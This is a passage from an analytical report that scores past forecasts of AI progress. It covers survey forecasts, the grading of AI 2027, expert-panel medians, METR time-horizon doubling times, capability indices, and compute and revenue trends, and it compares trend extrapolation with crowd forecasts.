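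The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and both happened. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats was 30%, and Epoch AI counts that as having happened too. The three Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Without the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the average is 0.14. The outcome of that question is disputable, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would be unable to settle it.

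### Timelines and accuracy

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected such machines later, on a leaderboard scale that runs from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

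People who think human-level AI is far off can still expect benchmark scores to climb quickly, because benchmarks leave out much of what human workers do. Having long timelines therefore didn't necessarily mean forecasting badly in a year of fast progress. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. They disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure the ability to do real work.

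The result also weakens an inference in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, which helped create the survey. The piece suggests, with a warning that the inference is naive, that the world may be on track for human-level machines in 2030, because respondents' median date was 2030 and their benchmark forecasts were about right. But respondents with later dates forecast the same benchmarks equally well, so the argument would support their dates just as much.

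A few well-known forecasters did very well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. Three AI Futures Project staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though these are only the ones who agreed to be named alongside their forecasts. They gained most on Cybench, where they predicted higher scores than the crowd did, and on a question about public concern. Their worst benchmark forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted scores that were too high.

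### Were the ranges wide enough?

The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 made their intervals too narrow, but the AI Digest respondents' intervals were about the right width overall. About a third of the respondents to each benchmark question added a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges on RE-Bench, 87% on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench, 86% on OSWorld and 77% on FrontierMath. Across all five benchmarks, about 557 of 684 ranges (81%) contained the result.

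This is less impressive than the number of ranges suggests, because everyone forecast the same five results. One more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the figure substantially. People who fill in an optional range may also be more careful than those who don't.

Forecasters did much worse in another survey from the same winter. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), a machine-learning researcher, complained that people held very confident opinions about where AI was going and would have been equally confident five years earlier. He invited readers to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030. For many quantities, he asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. In one question, he asked what share of the human participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat.

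Before any of the answers were known, Carlini (2025) could already show in *AI forecasting retrospective* that his readers were overconfident. Their ranges on the contest question were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. For example, if three people give the ranges 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%, at least two must be wrong. If each range really had a 90% chance of being right, about 90% of them should contain the answer on average. Readers could have given wider ranges, even 0–100%. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all his questions, both among people who expected very little of AI and among those who expected a great deal.

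The two surveys are compatible. Carlini's readers forecast two to five years ahead and AI Digest's respondents only one, and uncertainty about AI grows quickly the further ahead people forecast. Carlini's method also detects overconfidence only when readers disagree, so it would have found none if they had all given the same narrow range.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within about three years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

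That forecast missed by 10.5 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, so the skill score was −3.2. The record at the end of the year, 80.9%, was still below the mid-year forecast.

To grade the scenario as a whole, the authors estimated how fast each indicator was moving relative to their prediction. Their overall figure was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, at which something the scenario placed 12 months after its start would take about 18 months. The figure depended on how they averaged the 15 numerical predictions, 7 of which concerned compute. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred to average within categories such as compute and revenue first, so that compute would not dominate, and this gave between 58% and 66%. The result was lower because compute growth, which was mostly on schedule, counted for less.

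The forecasters' grade for their own prediction of METR's time horizon depends heavily on the baseline. The 80% horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

In a mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may reflect faster progress. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already reported that AI coding agents were improving faster than its authors expected, and two of them had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 and the other to 4.5. But the mid-2026 update also excluded the mid-2025 benchmark predictions because they were old, which removed the SWE-bench miss. The earlier and updated estimates therefore cover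 different sets of predictions.

The authors also chose the indicators and did the grading, so an outside opinion is useful. In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters examined the scenario's timeline models and concluded that superhuman coders would arrive later than the authors predicted. A year later, one of those forecasters, who had found the scenario farfetched, wrote that many of its specific predictions looked close to reality, though this was an impression and not a score.

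### The expert panel

Neither AI Digest's forecasts nor *AI 2027* came from a group typical of people who know about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Members of the public answer many of the same questions.

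Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute says the final 2026 score will be at least that high.

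The question asked for the best single system's score, and the experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the jump was only four problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. When the panel was answering, the best systems had each solved one. The median forecast was equivalent to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader added that the earlier systems had solved different problems, three in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had combined. If 33% stands as the final score, the experts' skill relative to a no-change forecast will be about 0.28, and any higher score will reduce it.

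The median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Across all of LEAP's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. Some members of an expert panel can therefore predict a jump that the panel's median misses.

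The panel's next forecast of this kind was of METR's 80% time horizon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked how long the longest horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. This result was already above the public's median and within 24 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

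The horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by 31 December. This is close to its average pace between 2019 and 2025, but much slower than the doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months that AI Futures Project's forecasters were using by then. The experts' median therefore looks like a continuation of the older, slower trend, though some of them may have reached a similar number by different reasoning.

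The best score so far on a benchmark can't fall, so checking forecasts before their target date can reveal underestimates but not overestimates. If AI Digest had looked only for forecasts that had already been exceeded, it could not have discovered that its respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. LEAP's misses are still informative because they came so early, but they don't show how often the panel's forecasts are too low.

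### Forecasts for 2026 that are still open

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The survey again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds a question about how much AI speeds up work. Its questions run to the end of the year, so the forecasts remain unresolved.

Cotra published her own forecasts in January 2026, after reviewing how she had done in 2025. As Ajeya Cotra describes it, she had been somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey. The exception was FrontierMath, on which o3 made its jump about a week after she answered. She and the other respondents had also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. For the end of 2026 she gave these medians:

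| Indicator | Value in January 2026 | Cotra's median for end-2026 | Latest reading found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | about 12 hours (February) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 161 (mid-2026) |

Both forecasts are unresolved. The second is almost a pure trend extrapolation, since the index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, which would take it from 154 to 169.5. The index was about halfway to the forecast value in AI Futures Project's mid-2026 reading.

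She also began her time horizon forecast with the trend since 2019, a doubling a little less than twice a year, which would put the horizon at somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Within weeks she thought this was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR, explains why. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, the estimate was weak evidence. She was more impressed that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's test that were longer than 8 hours. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure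 it. METR had too few long tasks to measure a horizon that long, and would need new ones even to measure 24 hours.

Cotra had also listed two less formal milestones, one easier and one harder, in each of five fields. She gave AI systems about an 80% chance of reaching each easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of reaching each harder one. If she is well calibrated, they should reach about four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), they had clearly reached two of the easier ones: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably reached a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder ones, which included organising a wedding, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was debatable,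 since AI systems had proved new results but might not be able to explain them well enough.

She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her forecasts could still be well calibrated, because three or four milestones by August could easily become the expected five by December. Two AI models did much of the checking, and some of the verdicts are judgment calls.

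### Who still underestimates?

The earlier underestimate of benchmark progress has mostly disappeared among the close followers of AI who answered AI Digest's survey, at least for 2025, but it persists in LEAP's medians on the two benchmark questions above. The most obvious explanation is selection. Epoch AI thinks AI Digest's respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world, and a bullish group will tend to do well in a year of rapid progress whether or not it is skilled. However, the more bullish half of the respondents did no better than the other half, so extra optimism stopped helping at some point.

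The gap between experts and superforecasters looks smaller than it did in 2022, when experts gave higher probabilities to the actual outcomes on all four AI questions. In LEAP's late-2025 survey the two groups mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on the time horizon. The median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 were low but slightly higher than the experts', so a lack of expertise in AI doesn't explain them.

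Any difference in accuracy between AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's experts partly reflects the years they were forecasting. AI Digest's survey was about 2025, and LEAP's two questions were about 2026, when coding agents improved faster than even AI Futures Project expected. Cotra, who made forecasts for both years, was too high on most benchmarks in 2025 and, by her own account, much too low on the time horizon in 2026. The 2026 AI Digest results will better separate the effect of the year from the effect of the group, because they will show how a similar audience did in the year that surprised the experts.

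## How well does continuing the trend line work?

Cotra based her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index almost entirely on its recent trend, and in the 2022 tournament even the group medians did not beat trend extrapolation over all the resolved questions. How well the method works depends on what forecasters plot the past values against, which curve they fit and how far back they start. A flexible enough curve can pass close to any set of past values, so a good fit is little evidence that the curve will predict future ones. Researchers therefore run backtests, in which they hide some of the data, usually the latest or strongest models, fit the curve to the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden data.

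### From training compute to a score

Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through them eventually gives impossible forecasts. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve instead, which starts flat near 0%, steepens in the middle and flattens again near 100%. If C is training compute, the curve is

score = σ(a + b log C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The forecaster estimates a and b from existing models, then plugs in the compute she expects a future model to use. This works only if extra compute improves every model on the curve by the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that each family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, has its own a and b. Most families have only three to five models, too few to fit a reliable curve.

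Developers also often train small models on extra data to make them cheap to run, which takes more compute than necessary to reach the same quality. David Owen adjusted for this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) by counting only the minimum compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well.

The S-curve is least reliable when scores are still low. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 5% last year and is 10% now, and compute grows by the same factor every year. The S-curve through these two points reaches 33% in two years. If last year's score had been 4%, it would reach 44%. A one-point difference in an old measurement changes the forecast by 11 points. Forecasters faced this problem with MATH in 2021, when the best score was 6.9%.

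Owen's backtest used BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he could predict the overall score from compute but not the scores on individual tasks. This result is out of date because it came before the reasoning models that raised scores without a matching increase in training compute.

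A more recent test found a large error even within a single training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes fitting an S-curve to the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on a common-sense benchmark called WinoGrande. The curve was fitted to the first 80,000 training steps and extrapolated to step 1.4 million, at about 18 times the compute. It fitted the early data well but overshot the later accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Extrapolating a substitute measure for AIME, a mathematics competition, worked much better, and the forecast almost exactly matched the measure's later value. However, a forecast of the substitute measure still has to be converted into an AIME score.

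Compute trends are hard to extend to the strongest models because their developers no longer disclose enough to estimate compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public records on 62 systems. He found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which leaves few points for fitting a curve from one to the other. Costa chose the systems himself, so these proportions may not hold for all models.

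### From some benchmarks to others

Ruan and colleagues avoided the need for compute figures by predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They began with a table of 77 open models from 21 families and their results on common benchmarks. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then looks for a few weighted averages of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three were enough to account for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. The researchers interpret the first as general ability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on these three, the forecast for a new benchmark is

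score = σ(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)

The method uses compute only to explain where abilities come from. Within a model family, each ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The method assumes that the same few abilities determine performance on the new benchmark, and that they relate to it in the same way in strong models as in weak ones.

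To test the second assumption, the researchers fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They chose tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that models seemed to go suddenly from guessing to succeeding. Predictions of these jumps were much more accurate when based on the three abilities than on training compute. For two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to fit the formula only to still weaker models, because too many of the original 47 were already near perfect.

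The researchers also used results from models no better than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The predictions were accurate, but they covered only GPT-4 on one agent test, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 on another. The best evidence against overfitting is that the curves they registered in May 2024 still predicted well when checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the original fit.

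These tests also predate reasoning models, and none of them involved predicting a date. To use the formula on next year's best model, a forecaster would need that model's scores on the other benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. The method is therefore closer to a nowcast. It can estimate a model's score on an expensive benchmark from its scores on cheap ones, but a forecaster needs another trend to predict when models will reach a given score.

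### From the date to a score

Pimpale and colleagues added such a trend. They tried six ways of predicting the best models' scores, starting from either compute or release date. Two went directly to the benchmark score along an S-curve. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve:

ability = c + d × (compute or date)

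score = σ(e + f × ability)

Ability was measured either by the first principal component of benchmark scores or by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's Elo rating rises when it wins a vote.

For the backtest, they took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The errors below are root-mean-square errors for the models at the frontier, in percentage points:

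| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute on both indirect routes and slightly worse on the direct one. Release date reflects progress in algorithms as well as growth in compute, though it has no causal effect on a model. The ranking is uncertain because each group contained few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be. The study also doesn't compare its forecasts with a no-change forecast.

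The study's forecasts for January 2026 are a better test, because the researchers published them in February 2025. They predicted Elo ratings from dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, since most frontier models had a public rating. AI Digest's survey had closed a few weeks earlier and covered the same three benchmarks, so the trend line and the survey can be compared. This report's author calculated the skill scores in the table, using the same starting scores for both.

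| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result | Trend skill | Survey skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

Like the survey, the trend line was too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench, though it was slightly closer on both. Some respondents had not extrapolated from Cybench's past scores, but doing so would probably have helped them only a little, because the trend forecast was four points above the survey median.

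The survey did far better on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unfair to the trend line. Its data came from eight models that METR had tested without much effort to get the best out of them, whereas the survey asked about the best score by any system. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might make their forecast too low. Their 95% interval for when a system would match the expert score of 1 was also very wide, running from August 2025 to May 2033. The best system had passed that score by the end of 2025.

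The harness can affect a score as much as a year or more of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore drew two trend lines, and the one for simple harnesses reached only 54% in January 2026. The 87% forecast came from a line that mixed their own results with the best public ones, so it extrapolated improvements in both harnesses and models.

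The trend in scores over time also reflects growth in spending on each answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to scores over time, with and without adjusting for the cost of running the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose about half as fast when they held cost fixed. Cost mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified and AIME. These are associations, but they suggest that anyone who extends the GPQA Diamond trend is also predicting that developers will keep spending more on each answer.

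### Doubling times

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so forecasters fit an exponential to it. If the longest horizon is h₀ on date t₀ and doubles every d days, then

h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

Continuing the trend line means extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that the horizon keeps growing by the same percentage each month, whatever happens to compute, algorithms or spending.

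In March 2025, METR's original paper on the measure, then titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. Over the next nine months, according to METR, horizons grew about sixfold. A seven-month doubling time predicts growth by a factor of 2.4 over that period, so actual growth was about 2.5 times the prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts METR's faster 2024 pace at a doubling every four months, which predicts growth by a factor of 4.8, much closer to the sixfold growth METR reported.

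The choice of starting year thus had a large effect. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave doubling times of 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It published them a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so that model can be used to test them out of sample. The forecasts below are again the author's own calculations. They start from Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and extend 73 days to the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The last column extends them to a full year.

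| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Forecast for 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 414 minutes | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 471 minutes | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 565 minutes | 92 hours |

After revising its method, METR measured a time horizon of 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. All three forecasts were too low, by factors of about 1.7, 1.5 and 1.3. Their skill scores relative to a forecast of no change, calculated from errors on a logarithmic scale, were 0.32, 0.48 and 0.70, so the forecast based on the shortest window did best.

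This is weak evidence for the shortest window, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 contains all three forecasts, and its lower end of 5.3 hours (318 minutes) is almost the same as the no-change forecast of 320 minutes. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, and applying the 89-day doubling time to each end gives forecasts of 300 and 1,287 minutes.

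The choice of tasks could have changed which forecast was most accurate. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 719 to 431 minutes if public tasks are excluded. The slowest trend's forecast of 414 minutes would then have been about 4% too low and the fastest trend's about 30% too high, assuming the starting value stayed the same. METR found that excluding public tasks usually changes a model's horizon by only 5% to 10%. The larger drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a handful of tasks on which it had improved sharply.

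The revision also makes the starting and final values slightly inconsistent, because it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates it. A revised starting value would probably be lower, which would lower the forecasts further and make the misses larger.

A forecast that starts from a record-holder's score may also be too high, because the model may hold the record partly through luck on the test's tasks. The fitted line is a safer starting point because it averages over several models. Checking the forecast on the day a new model sets a record creates a bias in the other direction, because records rise in steps and a trend line looks lowest relative to the record on that day. These biases partly offset each other here, but one pair of models isn't enough to show by how much.

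### How far back should the line start?

Over 73 days, the fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4. Over a year, they differ by a factor of almost five, which is far more than the usual error in METR's measurements. A forecaster looking a year ahead therefore has to decide which past period's trend is the best guide.

A long window includes more models, so one odd measurement matters less. But it also averages over conditions that may no longer apply. If progress sped up in 2024, a line that starts in 2019 will be too shallow and may already be below the latest models. A short window adapts faster but lets a few models determine the slope. METR re-estimated only 14 models for the January update, all from 2023 or later, and 11 of them set records. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days. It gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on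 even fewer models.

Longer-window estimates also change slowly as new data arrive. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results, which includes models up to April 2026, shows doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Both are close to the January figures, even though Opus 4.6 was well above both trends.

Some evidence from a related problem suggests that recent data deserve more weight. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions, such as patents and medical papers from different years, and predicted each model's accuracy on the next period's questions. Using only the latest period's accuracy reduced the average error by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data, compared with averaging all past periods. On monthly data, every method that fitted a trend or weighted recent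 periods more heavily did better still, including simple linear extrapolation. However, these tests followed the same models as the questions changed, whereas a frontier trend follows new models on much the same questions. The study supports using recent data but doesn't show whether a frontier trend should start in 2023 or 2024.

The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used, not only on the dates. METR's older set of tasks, used before the January update, gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the new set gave 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Costa compared seven systems on both sets and estimated that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast based on the old set's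 doubling time would therefore probably be too low when checked against the new set, even if the underlying trend hadn't changed.

### A straight line through a composite index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method that Ho and colleagues describe. They give each model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, then look for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

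score of a model on a benchmark = σ(s × (A − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the formula can place all of them on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then drew a straight line through the models that set a new record when they came out:

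A(t) = A₀ + g × (t − t₀)

The estimated yearly gain in ability, g, is 0.55 units, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ECI uses a rescaled version of these units. The method calculates abilities without using dates or compute, so the steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Extending the line does assume that the same yearly gain will continue.

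In a backtest, the researchers fitted the line to data up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. Its predictions were slightly too low, probably because of reasoning models, which set every later record in their data. The researchers deliberately chose the worst time to start, just before the first of these models appeared, so a small miss is a fairly good result.

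Over the whole period, the best fit with two straight lines bends in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The method used to find such bends is prone to false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. But METR's time horizons also seem to have started growing faster in 2024, which makes a real change more likely.

A second out-of-sample check, also the author's arithmetic, uses the ECI itself. The record on 11 December 2025 was 154.7. Epoch AI's estimate of the recent pace, from data up to that month, was 15 points a year. Extending this over the 266 days to 3 September 2026 gives

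154.7 + 15 × 266/365 ≈ 165.6

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that day, scored 167. The forecast missed by 1.4 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 12.3, for a skill of about 0.89. The choice of window mattered here too. At the pace before April 2024, which Ho and colleagues estimate was about half as fast, the forecast would have been about 160, nearly 7 points too low.

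Like the check on Opus 4.6, this one ends on a release day, and the choice of date affects whether the trend looks too high or too low. The same line gives about 163 for the end of June, about 2 points above the latest reading of 161, but it was just over 1 point too low in September. Both errors are small next to a year's growth. Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in, so the starting value can change slightly after the forecast.

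### Why a composite may be easier to extrapolate

A single benchmark may be informative for only a year or two before it saturates. A forecaster who starts early has to guess the steep part of the S-curve from its flat beginning, but waiting too long leaves little to predict. The trend in a composite score, which combines several benchmarks, covers more years and doesn't have to flatten at 100%.

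Combining benchmarks also averages out some of their peculiarities, which fits Owen's finding that overall scores were more predictable than individual tasks. Ho and colleagues tested how well different measures predict METR's time horizons by fitting a line to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checking it on the rest. Their combined ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. Six of the 18 did better than the combined scores, including FrontierMath at 97%, but each of these had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, and high correlations are easy to get from so few points.

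Part of the advantage comes from predicting an easier target. The composite assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which hides the differences between models that make single benchmarks hard to predict. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall ability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. A forecaster could predict next year's index correctly and still be wrong about a coding test, depending on which company's model is ahead.

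To turn an index forecast into a benchmark score, a forecaster also needs the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. These are most uncertain for new, hard benchmarks, on which almost every model has scored close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would make the forecast scores too low.

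## How well are compute, prices and spending forecast?

Forecasters have made large errors on compute, prices and revenue, even though these trends should be easier to extend than a benchmark's because they have no ceiling of 100%. In the forecasts that researchers have scored, people overestimated growth in compute and underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue. Published estimates of how fast prices have fallen differ so much that the same forecast can look excellent against one series and worse than useless against another.

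### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Some of the evidence on compute comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters competed for prize money on 111 questions with horizons of six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using the crowd's combined forecast when each question closed. Between 25 and 100 people contributed to each forecast.

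The questions covered benchmark records, compute, economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, and the number of new preprints in branches of machine learning. For compute, forecasters predicted the performance per dollar of the best graphics processors (GPUs) and the total computing power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

Prieto checked for bias by finding where each result fell in the crowd's probability distribution. A result was at the 30th percentile if the crowd had given a 30% chance to that value or a lower one. If a crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across all 69 questions, they did not differ significantly from an even spread. But pooling the questions hid opposite errors. Benchmark results tended to fall high in the crowd's distributions, as they did in Steinhardt's contest,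 while results for compute and preprints tended to fall low. The economic results were also slightly low, but chance could explain the difference.

Some of the overestimates were severe. When the crowd's median forecast was too high, the result fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more than half the time. For a well-calibrated crowd, that would happen only a fifth of the time.

The crowd's accuracy was modest. Metaculus's logarithmic score for numerical questions is positive when the crowd put more probability near the actual value than an even spread over the question's range would have. Higher scores are better, unlike in the version defined earlier. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the tournament's forecasts did worse than an even spread. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder or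 attracted less careful forecasting. Differences in the questions' ranges could also affect the comparison, because an even spread is easy to beat when the range is very wide.

Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead. In an earlier Metaculus series, top forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions in late 2019 and early 2020, and their forecasts scored much better, with an average of 1.77. But only 11 of the numerical questions in that series had resolved, and the two sets of questions differed, so the gap is weak evidence that choosing forecasters more carefully helps.

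Prieto doubts that the compute questions measured AI compute. Most TOP500 machines run numerical simulations and don't train AI models, and some of the fastest have no GPUs. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the chips going into AI data centres and still have predicted too high a total for the list. Prieto gives only one result for the whole compute category, so it is unclear whether the forecasts of GPU performance per dollar were any better. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they show little about how people forecast compute now.

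### Extending the training-compute trend

Training compute is a more direct test. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts growth in the compute of the largest models at five times a year. Two and a half years at that pace would give

2 × 10²⁵ × 5^2.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

by September 2025. The largest published estimate by then was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4. The trend forecast was thus too high by a factor of 2.2, but a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 25. On a logarithmic scale, the trend has a skill of 0.75. With growth of four times a year instead of five, the forecast would have been 6.4 × 10²⁶ and the skill 0.92.

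The trend erred in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd but was far more accurate than a forecast of no growth. The test slightly favors the trend, because Epoch AI published the growth rate in September 2025, after most of the growth had happened. xAI, like most developers, keeps its exact figures private, so part of the factor of 2.2 may be error in the estimate for Grok 4.

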